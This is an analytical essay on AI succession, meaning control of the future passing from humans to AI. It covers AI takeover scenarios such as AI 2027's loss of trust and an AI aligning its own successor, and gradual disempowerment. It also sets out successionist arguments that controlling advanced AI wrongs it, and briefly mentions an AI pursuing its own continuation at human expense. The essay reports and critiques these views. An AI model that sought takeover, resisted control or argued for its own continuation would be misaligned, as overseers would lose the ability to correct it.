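# Costs of delaying AI succession weighed against the risk of a worthless future

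## What AI succession is and what a delay would postpone

AI succession is the transfer of control over civilization's future from humans to AI systems, whether humans hand it over or lose it, and whether or not they survive. A successionist holds that this would be acceptable or good, at least if the successor is worthy. Much of the disagreement between successionists and their critics is about timing. Delaying succession has drawbacks, and the extra years may or may not lead to a better successor.

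Accelerationists want faster AI development, and many of them expect humans to stay in charge and enjoy the results. A successionist, meanwhile, can favour a very long wait. Successionists disagree about what should happen to humans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes some who oppose human torment and destruction but remain open to digital species replacing humanity. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), a researcher from a major AI company goes further and says it would be fine if no humans survived.

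### Three forms of succession

In the most extreme form of AI succession, AI systems kill everyone and carry on without them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. They argue that because people live in many places and under very different conditions, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. A capable enough system with a badly specified objective could cause extinction without hatred or consciousness. Extinction alone is not succession, though, because a plague could kill everyone and leave no machine in control.

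In the second form, humans stay alive, perhaps comfortably, but permanently lose their power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without a machine revolt. Economies and states serve people tolerably well today partly because they need people's participation. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and labour has received around 60 percent of GDP for more than a century. Once AI does the work more cheaply, people stop earning wages, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Firms that insist on slow human oversight lose to firms that drop it. Humans might keep growing richer while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy, in which case the second form leads to the first. This argument is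 based on incentives, and nobody has observed the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues add that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The remaining form is a handover by consent. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) describes several ways this could happen. Governments could give political rights to digital minds, which might be so numerous that they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. Rival factions could agree to let AI systems decide, each expecting them to decide in its favor. Or people could come to see how often humans get moral questions wrong and leave the biggest ones to AI systems. Before a handover, he wants strong evidence that the systems are not scheming, skill at philosophy, stable preferences that still respond to good reasons, and a record of sound decisions on smaller matters such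 as running a company. He says the preferences of present systems are not stable enough.

He compares this to representative democracy, in which voters also hand power to others. The comparison's most important weakness is that voters can dismiss their representatives, whereas humans might not be able to take control back from AIs. Bentham's Bulldog discussed the idea on a podcast for Forethought, a research organisation, where one topic was whether humans should keep the ability to take control back at all.

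Consent also has to come from someone in a position to give it. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) thinks successionist ideologies are false and dangerous, but accepts that a far wiser humanity might choose some kind of handover after reflection. He objects that successionists often defend that distant possibility and then act as if the defence justified any succession that competition happens to produce.

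### When control has passed

The handover is the point after which humans can no longer take back control from AI systems. That point is harder to identify than to define. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes between handing over trust and handing over decisions. People hand over trust when they put AI systems in a position to take over if the systems chose to. They hand over decisions when the systems make the decisions in practice, even if a human still signs off on each step. Kokotajlo compares this second handover to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier.

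People who have handed over only decisions might still take them back, like a king who can still say no. Once they have handed over trust, they can regain control only if the machines allow it. *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Kokotajlo co-wrote, reaches this point around September 2027 in the version that ends in an AI takeover. For months afterwards, executives and politicians keep issuing orders and the AI systems keep obeying them.

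One reader of Kokotajlo's draft objected that a company's employees could wreck it if they all acted together, yet nobody says the shareholders have placed their trust in them. The objection has some force, because in a society with many rival AI systems watching one another, succession would be a matter of degree, and historians might never agree on the day it happened.

*three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) considers cases in which a company, a government or humanity as a whole puts AI systems in charge and the systems later give the decisions back. Such an arrangement is delegation as long as people can revoke it, and becomes succession only once they can't. But the right to revoke is of little use to people who lack the skill to exercise it. A commenter on the same piece warned that human institutions could formally remain in place while the people in them forget how to do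 the work, and that this would be hardest to notice when the AI systems were performing best.

### Superintelligence, alignment and the state of AI in December 2026

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that equals or surpasses humans at all or almost all cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain, or even all of humanity combined. Such a system would be better than the best mathematicians at mathematics, the best generals at strategy, and the best people in every other field.

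Alignment is the propensity of an AI system to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A travel assistant that gets a cheap fare by breaking into the airline's computers, rather than by searching for one, is not aligned in that respect. Control is the ability to influence what a system does, including to stop it. It is separate from alignment because people could still be unable to stop an aligned system.

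In December 2026 this is a practical concern for the companies that might build such systems. The newest public models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and in November the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue (*AI #195*, 2026). Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their strongest internal models are safe to release, according to an Axios report relayed by Parekh (*AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, 2026), and people inside both companies are now also arguing about whether to train new ones. OpenAI was already appealing for a slowdown in September (Curi, Mills and Fried, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). On November 30 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to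 how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each increase (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Competing incentives in the industry could make an actual slowdown unlikely, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, 2026).

### What a delay can postpone

A call to delay AI may mean stopping research on more capable systems. It may mean holding back deployment, so that the systems exist but their makers keep them out of general use. Or it may mean delaying only the handover, so that people use the systems as widely as they like but keep the power to overrule, replace or switch them off.

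Bostrom's model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) separates the years until AGI is technically ready from any deliberate pause between that point and its release at scale. It does not include a separate period in which society has released AGI but still keeps control of it.

A country could postpone the handover to AI for forty years without delaying AI research or deployment. During that time, it could let AI systems diagnose patients, design drugs and manage treatment. Kokotajlo uses a hospital to illustrate a small handover, in which the managers put an AI system in charge of much of their patients' care because it is more competent than the staff, and accept that it could kill those patients if it chose to. This requires a great deal of trust within the hospital, but people still run the legislature, the courts and the army. Regulators can withdraw the system's licence,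 and the country keeps enough trained doctors to manage without it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment while people retain real decision rights and the means to change the arrangement.

A company could keep its best system from the public and still lose control of it in-house. In *AI 2027*, the decisive step comes when a company has an internal system, running as many thousands of copies, design and align its own successor. A ban on further research also might not prevent the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, if the systems already on sale were good enough to replace most workers.

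Most published arguments about waiting concern superintelligence. Bostrom looks for the best date to launch it, Kokotajlo's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes policies for delaying it, and OpenAI's proposal would cap it. These arguments apply to succession only to the extent that superintelligence and the handover arrive together.

Altman and Brockman write that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Amadori and colleagues describe experts who predict that humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or become permanently powerless. They also describe a school that assumes the operators will keep control, and that the first state or company to build superintelligence will dominate all the others. If that school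 is right, superintelligence could arrive without succession, leaving a few extremely powerful humans in control. Arguments for building superintelligence early would then not justify an early handover, since an obedient system could presumably cure diseases as well as a sovereign one.

### The choice and its costs

The dispute is over how to weigh a loss from waiting, which is close to certain but stops growing when the wait ends, against a loss from going ahead, which may never happen but could be permanent. The usual way to compare them is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. By this method, a 1 percent chance of losing 5,000 lives counts as a loss of 50 lives.

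The permanent loss at issue is an existential catastrophe, which Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, defines as an outcome that destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. A war that killed billions would not count if the survivors could rebuild, but a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might. Such a tyranny would also be a case of lock-in, a state of the world that has become practically impossible to change. Succession could cause an existential catastrophe even if the machines thrived, because it could lead to a worthless future, one that lasts but contains little or nothing of value, such as a galaxy full of capable machines that feel nothing.

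The loss from waiting is bounded for civilization, but it is total for someone who dies in the third year of a ten-year pause. It is near-certain only if superintelligence would deliver its benefits soon after it arrived. It also stays bounded only if the wait ends, and Bostrom (2026) warns that a temporary moratorium could become permanent.

Opponents of waiting press four costs:

1. Deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, or some 62 million a year, and he expects superintelligence to develop cures for disease and therapies against ageing.
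2. Forgone benefits to the living, such as better health, greater wealth and protection from dangers that have nothing to do with AI.
3. Lost cosmic resources. Stars burn and their energy goes unused for as long as nobody colonizes space, a loss that Bostrom's 2003 paper named astronomical waste.
4. The control needed to enforce the wait. Stopping every company and government from building something they want may take a strong apparatus of surveillance and force, and Bostrom fears that it would push the future in a totalitarian direction.

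How much each loss from delay matters depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who already exist matter. On an impersonal view, possible future lives also count, so preventing them is a loss. If a virus painlessly left everyone infertile, the harm on the person-affecting view would be the last generation's grief and hardship, while the greater harm on the impersonal view would be the absence of everyone who would have come after. Deaths and forgone benefits weigh heavily on the person-affecting view. Lost cosmic resources matter mainly on the impersonal view. The permanent loss from a bad succession is also largest on that view, so anyone who counts possible future people as a reason against delay must also count them as a reason against risking a bad succession.

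## Why some thinkers welcome AI successors and oppose waiting

Richard Sutton is probably the most eminent AI researcher who welcomes succession. A computer scientist at the University of Alberta, he won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from the rewards they bring. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divides the history of the universe into four great stages. Dust came first and formed stars, the stars made planets, life arose on planets, and people are now designing new minds. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, so parents can raise a clever child without knowing what makes it clever. Sutton expects designers to understand the minds they build and to change them as they like. This doesn't describe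 today's AI systems well, because their makers train them on huge amounts of data and then have to investigate what the training produced.

In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton urges people to embrace this step with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He objects to holding AI back mainly on political grounds. "So many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control," he told an audience in Singapore, according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), and he fears that such control would stifle cooperation and turn authoritarian. He did not call for a race, and guessed that superintelligent agents would take several decades to build. In Singapore he called the likely outcome an "unalloyed good". He was more guarded with Patel, saying that some kinds of succession would be bad and that people should be able to choose change rather than have it imposed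 on them.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, held a similar view much earlier. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected robots to inherit human culture and outgrow their makers. In *Robot* (1999), he wrote that people should give these machines every advantage and step aside once humanity has nothing more to contribute, preferably after a comfortable retirement.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that values change from one generation to the next and will keep changing with or without AI. People from the distant past would find much about the present appalling. He therefore suspects that much of the fear of AI is fear of the future, and he asks why strange values should be worse in a machine that inherited human culture than in a distant human descendant. One answer is that a human descendant will almost certainly feel pleasure and pain, however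 strange their values, while a machine may not.

### Faggella and the worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs the market research firm Emerj, has done the most to turn these ideas into a movement. He thinks the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and wise that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". That definition comes from a WIRED report, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, on a symposium he held.

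A Vox reporter attended a second invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Faggella told the audience that consciousness might be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humanity carries that flame now, he said, but if AI could carry it much further, perhaps people should let it. The audience applauded loudly. Over drinks afterwards, some guests preferred to call themselves transhumanists, meaning they want to use technology to improve the human species and keep some version of it going. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then let the AI direct its own evolution, and accepted that only a select group of humans would survive.

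Vox says that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. It cites, among other evidence, an invitation-only event with guests from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape US policy. But the event can't show how common the belief is among people who weren't invited. Faggella himself told Brad Carson, a former congressman who wants AI to remain a tool, that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that David A. Price called successionists the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay about them.

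Faggella wants a worthy successor, but not as soon as possible. In an interview, Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, he sorts opinions about the future by destination and method. The destination may be humanity as it is, an enhanced humanity that uses AI mostly as a tool, or intelligence far beyond the human. The method may be strict control, collaboration through treaties and international bodies, or no regulation. Faggella favours reaching intelligence beyond the human through collaboration, and says it may make sense to spend a while at the enhanced-humanity stage first. He denies that going "pedal to the metal" would automatically produce a worthy successor. He says Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent scientists warning about AI risk, favours the same method and is open to a much more gradual ascent. The two seem to disagree mainly about how long to wait and how much of humanity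 to keep.

His own writing says much the same. In an undated essay, Faggella's *The International Governance of AI*, he treats an arms race as the default and a war in the age of AGI as a threat to human existence. He proposes a global body with two jobs:

- Steering. The body would keep an up-to-date map of possible futures, good and bad, with support from the public and from national leaders.
- Transparency. It would set standards for building and using the technology, and a task force would look for stockpiling and reckless development.

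He admits that uniting the world in this way may be impossible without a war that could kill everyone. He also concedes that ungoverned competition might produce a more capable AI, better able to survive and fill the galaxy. Still, he favors coordination, and his podcast has a series on AGI governance. This position is reasonable for a successionist, because someone who believes that the galaxy's whole future depends on the quality of the successor has a great deal to lose from a bad one, and so has a reason to wait.

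### The accelerationists

Physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement in 2022 under the name Based Beff Jezos. According to Vox, he calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards ever more intelligent systems. He wants people to further that drive by developing AI as fast as they can. He has also written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so he is a successionist as well as an accelerationist.

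Many of e/acc's admirers expect a much better future for humans than being replaced by AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but he predicts an age of radical abundance for people. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x risk* notes that he has likened slowing AI down to murder because of the lives that AI could save. That argument is based on benefits to humans, so it would be much weaker if AI then replaced them. Vox also lists OpenAI's Sam Altman, who once posted to Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me", but a friendly post is weak evidence that he shares e/acc's beliefs.

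### Is succession inevitable?

Some opponents of waiting say that it would gain nothing, because succession will come anyway. Sutton gave Patel the argument for inevitability in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose one view of how the world should be run, and there is no consensus on the matter.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
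4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

He concludes that AI systems, or humans enhanced by AI, will inevitably take over. That would make delay pointless only if nobody can change the timing of succession or what the successor is like, or if neither matters.

AI succession may not be inevitable. Governments that agree on very little can still agree to avoid a particular danger. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although France and China carried on for years, which shows how much trouble holdouts can cause. Countries may also become better at coordinating, perhaps with AI's help. Humans dominate other animals largely through intelligence, but the most intelligent humans rarely run countries. A much larger gap in intelligence might matter more. Sutton's conclusion also allows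 for enhanced humans, so someone could accept all four steps of his argument and still work to keep AI systems from taking charge. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that participants in a 2023 panel with Sutton agreed that history contains unexpected downturns and that individual decisions can therefore be consequential.

Even if succession is certain, its date could still be open. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, holds that people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it, and proposes a delay until 2040. Faggella likewise writes that people may be able to slow the evolution of intelligence but not stop it. Death is certain too, but people still care whether they die at 30 or at 80. More years under human control could be worth having for their own sake, even if they did nothing to improve the successor.

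The character of the successor matters even more. Patel accepts all four of Sutton's steps but still wants to influence the outcome. He says that a Russian in the 1900s who thought the tsar was ruining the country should still have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successor launched this year had a 40 percent chance of creating a worthless future and one launched in 2040 had a 30 percent chance. That ten-point difference would remain even if succession were certain. Waiting might not reduce the risk at all, but that would be a separate objection.

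A determinist could reply that competition will determine both the date and the character of succession. Delay would then be useless, but so would acceleration, and Sutton's wish for voluntary change would make no sense, because nobody can volunteer for something they cannot refuse. The determinist would have no more reason to oppose a pause than to support one, apart from any downsides of the attempt itself.

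Believing that succession is inevitable may also help bring it about. In an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it, and that the people who predict it most loudly are the ones building it. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that people who work close to AGI feel a tension between their work and its dangers, which draws them to stories in which they are heroes on the right side of history. Both points are reasons to check the argument for succession carefully, but it could still be true even if people believe it because it comforts them.

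### Would control wrong our offspring?

Another argument for letting AI systems take over says that people would be mistreating them by refusing. Sutton told the 2023 panel that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people should regard some of them as more like citizens than tools. (He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.) With the parental comparison spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

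1. AI systems made from human knowledge and culture are humanity's children.
2. Grown children are entitled to pursue their own goals, and parents who keep them under control wrong them.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI systems are like grown children.
4. Therefore, people who keep such systems under control wrong them.

Sutton himself weakens the opening premise. He told Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as offspring to be proud of or as something alien and horrifying. If so, people who don't see them as family aren't making a mistake. Kinship also wouldn't settle much about whether to trust AIs with power. Patel points out that the Nazis were human, and that anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would worry about handing it power. He suggests raising AI as decent parents raise children, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its life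 in detail. Sutton asked in reply whether there are any universal values that everyone can agree on. There may not be, but parents teach honesty without such agreement.

The comparison with grown children also supports something weaker than succession. A daughter who turns eighteen may leave home, vote and ignore her parents' advice, but she doesn't acquire the right to run their lives. Citizenship for AI systems could mean sharing power with humans. It would lead to succession only if something further happened, such as digital minds becoming so numerous that they outvote everyone else, as Bentham's Bulldog describes.

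A larger gap in the argument is that it gives people a reason not to restrain minds that already exist, but little reason not to delay making new ones. Even if advanced AI systems would have interests and people would owe them freedom, those duties would begin only when the systems existed. A couple who put off having a child for ten years haven't imprisoned anybody, and neither has a country that puts off building a new kind of mind. The argument may even favour waiting, because if people could run a system safely only by keeping it captive, and captivity would wrong it, they shouldn't build it yet.

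Duties to future beings also don't determine which beings people should make. Imagine that a laboratory can build one of two minds. The first would be content to share the world with humans, and the second would be miserable unless it ruled alone. The laboratory would owe decent treatment to whichever mind it built. But if it builds the first, the second never exists and so has no complaint. A critic may say that designing a mind to enjoy its place is a sinister way to get its consent, and that seems right for a mind designed to enjoy slavery. This objection rules out some designs, but it doesn't give anyone a duty to build the mind that wants to rule.

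### Defending a future that may not be the best one

Some successionists appeal directly to value rather than talking about children. Matthew Barnett gives a utilitarian defence of replacing humans. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", unfair bias towards one's own species, because Musk didn't want digital minds to take over. At the New York symposium, Faggella mocked the idea of tying morality forever to "23 chromosomes".

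Vox's reporter answers that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This claim about the nature of value is contested, but people can object to being replaced without relying on it. A family may refuse to give up its house to neighbours who would enjoy it more, and a small nation may resist annexation without proving that its culture is better. Similarly, people could accept that a successor would be wiser and happier than they are and still refuse to make way for it. They don't have to share the view, which Faggella attributes to his friend Roman Yampolskiy, that posthuman value doesn't matter.

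Successionists respond, with good reason, that everyone else could use the same permission. An AI system might pursue its own continuation at human expense, and the founders of an AI company might insist on their dream of building it. The permission therefore has to cover defending what one already has, but not taking what belongs to others. With that limit, it doesn't justify a machine seizing the world or a company gambling with everyone else's future. The limited permission offers less protection against the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which humans might lose their place through ordinary buying and selling, without anyone violating their rights.

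Another question is who "we" are. Some people say they feel no closer to humans living ten thousand years from now than to a machine civilization of that time. They can give up the distant human future without much regret, but they can't give it up on behalf of people who care about it. If a worthy successor would fill the galaxy with happy lives, people who turned it down might be within their rights and still forgo most of the good the future could have held.

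## The astronomical waste argument for safety over speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed, though he began with the energy lost while space stays unsettled. Anyone who values the happy lives an AI successor could create seems to have a similar reason to want that successor soon.

### Counting the lives

He made his estimate for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs. He assumed that a future civilization could run human minds as computer simulations. The calculation goes as follows:

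1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars, or ten trillion.
2. With very advanced technology, one star could power about 10^42 computer operations per second, so all the stars together could power 10^55.
3. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and simulating convincing surroundings for it wouldn't add much. Dividing 10^55 by 10^17 leaves room for 10^38 minds at a time.
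4. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay forgoes 10^38 lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so each second forgoes about 3 × 10^28 lives, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Bostrom also makes the estimate for a future with only biological humans. If 10 billion of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives, over a thousand times the number of people now alive. Both estimates could easily be wrong by several powers of ten, but Bostrom's argument only requires the numbers to be huge.

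At first, this looks like an overwhelming case for haste to a standard utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being. Bringing colonization forward by even one second would create at least ten trillion good lives, a benefit few charities could match.

### Why a small cut in risk is worth a long wait

The case for haste leaves out the possibility that colonization never happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying colonization by a century would lose only a tiny fraction of the life that could exist beyond Earth, while never colonizing would lose all of it.

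Some simple algebra gives the exchange rate between the two losses. Let T be the number of years for which the future stays usable, with every year equally valuable, and let p be the probability that civilization gets to use them. The expected future is then p × T years. A delay of d years removes d years from the usable future, so it costs p × d. If the delay also raises the probability of success by Δp, it gains about Δp × T. The gain equals the cost at the break-even delay:

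d = (Δp / p) × T

If T is a billion years, p is close to 1 and Δp is one percentage point, the break-even delay is 10 million years. Bostrom likewise says that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

The number of lives per second multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from failure equally, so it cancels out of the formula. The result depends almost entirely on how long the future lasts. Someone who thinks simulated minds are worthless can therefore accept the figure of ten million years, and so can someone who thinks Bostrom has overestimated the number of stars by a factor of a thousand.

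A given improvement in the odds of success justifies a longer delay when success is less likely. If p is 0.5, a one-percentage-point improvement justifies a delay of about 20 million years, because postponing a future that may never happen loses less expected value. By the same formula, a ten-year pause is justified if it cuts the risk by at least about one in a hundred million. Bostrom goes slightly too far when he says that even the slightest effect on the probability of colonization outweighs any effect on its date, since a cut of one in a trillion would justify a delay of less than nine hours. But a pause that noticeably improves safety would easily pass the test, which is why he tells utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four".

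In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord reaches a similar exchange rate without assuming that every year is equally valuable. He compares the share of humanity's lifespan that faster progress would gain with the proportional increase in the chance of survival. Raising that chance from 80 to 81 percent is a proportional increase of 1.25 percent. If humanity could last a million years, about as long as a typical species, and spent most of them at a high, roughly constant level of value, that increase would be worth as much as reaching every later stage 12,500 years sooner.

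Ord also shows that how much a delay loses depends on how the future ends. If the stars burn out on a fixed date, a year's delay means one year less at the end. But if humanity destroys itself with some technology that it will eventually invent, slower progress may postpone that invention. The delay then loses nothing and even adds a year at today's level of well-being. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* concludes that nobody knows enough about this to be confident that faster progress is good overall. Bostrom's argument uses the fixed date, the assumption less favourable to waiting. The formula also simplifies the physics, because resources needn't drain away at exactly one billionth a year.

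### What the argument assumes

The ten-million-year figure rests on five premises:

- Future lives are good on the whole.
- Value adds up across lives, so a billion happy people are a thousand times as good as a million.
- A good life counts the same whenever somebody lives it.
- Failure is permanent.
- What people do now changes the probability of success.

If future lives were bad on balance, each year of delay would spare people misery, and making colonization more likely would do harm. Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that future lives would be good. Most people think that present lives are typically worth living, and a civilization able to settle other galaxies could presumably provide at least tolerable conditions. But its ability to travel between stars is no evidence that it would choose to provide them for everyone.

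Value may not keep adding up forever. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, describes a utopia of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living in peace and freedom, and says that on a common-sense view it would have at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. If value levels off in this way, the last ten million years of a billion-year future would add almost no value, so cosmic waste would be an even weaker reason to hurry. But the interests of people alive today would matter more by comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that the entire future could be worth no more than a trillion good lives. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would then be worth ten billion lives. If an early superintelligence would prevent all 62 million deaths a year, and each death counted as the loss of one good life, about 160 years of waiting would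 cancel the gain.

Discounting shortens the justified delay more drastically. At a rate of 1 percent a year, even an endless future is worth only about 100 present years, and a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of about one year. At 0.1 percent, the same cut justifies about ten years. Bostrom says his conclusion can hold with some discounting, but the justified delay stays enormous only if the rate is tiny. Ord rejects discounting well-being merely because it comes later. Economists discount money partly because people can invest it and partly because later generations will probably be richer, and neither reason makes a later person's pain matter less. Ord also cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others.

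If failure weren't permanent, it would be just another delay. If a civilization could recover from a catastrophe in 10,000 years, reducing the risk of that catastrophe by one percentage point would justify waiting only 100 years. Barnett (2026) disputes that an AI takeover would be a failure at all, arguing in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* that the machines might go on to settle space themselves.

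Success also has to last, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it would. *High risk, low reward* gives a simple model in which every century has the same risk of extinction. If that risk is 20 percent, the expected future is worth only four times as much as one century. If it is 0.1 percent, the future is worth nearly a thousand times as much. By the formula, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk from superintelligence then justifies a wait of roughly four years in the first case and a thousand in the second. This is awkward for people who think existential risk is very high, because a future that will probably end soon for some other reason is less worth protecting.

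Their usual answer is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall and stay low. In Thorstad's calculations, this answer works only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He considers an action that cuts this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent. The action is worth sixteen centuries of human life if the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1 percent per century, but only a tenth of a century if the danger lasts fifty centuries. He finds no good reason to expect a sufficiently sharp fall, but he sets aside the possibility that AI could bring one about. That is a large omission in a debate about AI succession, because a competent successor in control of the whole world might keep other dangers near zero.

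*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that Thorstad's argument works only if the chance of reducing existential risk to almost nothing is extremely small. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to put either a very high or a very low probability on humanity surviving for a billion years. This seems a good reply, because even a 1 percent chance of a billion-year future makes the expected future ten million years long, and cutting risk by one percentage point then gains 100,000 years in expectation. Some critics still object to relying on forecasts over such periods, or to making large bets on tiny probabilities.

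If nothing people do changes the probability of success, Δp is zero and so is the break-even delay. A pause would then only waste resources. Waiting can also lower the probability of success, because a nuclear war or an engineered plague might end civilization in the meantime. Bostrom's figure leaves out this background risk, the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence. If it were 0.1 percent a year, and superintelligence would have removed it, a one-percentage-point cut in AI risk would justify only about ten years of waiting. At 0.001 percent a year, the same cut would justify about a thousand years. A pause of millions of years makes sense only if waiting is almost perfectly safe, but a pause of a few years can make sense at a much higher background risk.

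### When only existing people count

Bostrom makes an exception for utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view, since they don't count the trillions of potential lives lost with each second of delay. What they should do depends on whether anyone alive today could live to enjoy the settled universe.

If nobody alive when Bostrom was writing could live long enough to benefit from space colonization, sudden extinction would shorten roughly six billion lives by perhaps 40 years on average. He considers this a huge disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian might then do more good by working on one of those, depending on their skills and opportunities.

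The second possibility is that technology stops ageing soon enough for some people alive today to live for billions of years, with greatly expanded minds. In 2003 Bostrom thought it would be unwarranted to put the chance of this below about 1 percent. The benefit could be so large that even this chance would dominate the calculation, provided that extra life and greater mental powers don't quickly lose their value. People alive today would lose that chance if humanity went extinct, or if they died of old age before the technology arrived. Utilitarians who count only existing people therefore have to balance speed against safety, while those who also count possible people should choose safety whenever the two conflict. In 2026 Bostrom returned to the question with models that count only existing people, and left the impersonal perspective for later work.

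### The rule of maximizing an acceptable outcome

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom turned the argument into a rule of thumb called Maxipok. Under this rule, people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He supported it with a cautious scenario in which humanity never leaves Earth but keeps a population of one billion for another billion years. That comes to 10^16 lives of a century each. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

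Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this tiny reduction is larger than it looks, because it has to apply to the total risk over ten million centuries. Even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of surviving that long requires the average risk per century to be below about two in a million, whereas many people who worry about existential risk put this century's at 15 to 20 percent. People alive today can do something about this century's risk but little about the risk in the year 500,000. The break-even formula needs the same caution. Its Δp has to be a change in the chance of getting the whole long future, so making one launch of superintelligence safer counts in full only if no great danger comes after it.

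Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, accepts that the distant future matters most but says that avoiding catastrophe may not be the best way to improve it, because changes to values, laws and institutions can also last, much as the QWERTY keyboard outlived the typewriter. Bostrom replied that getting permanently stuck in a very bad state already counts as an existential catastrophe. He also said that many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best possible course over time. If they do, a modest improvement now makes little difference, and Maxipok works well. He conceded that the concept of existential catastrophe is less useful if possible futures range continuously from bad to good.

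*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which Maxipok leads to the wrong choice. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make civilization 5 percent worse for the rest of its existence. The expected value of the future is 99 percent of its full value without the government and 95 percent with it. Maxipok still favours the government, because under that rule only the chance of avoiding catastrophe matters. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that surviving civilizations would all converge on a future close to the best possible. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it so as to keep their existing values.

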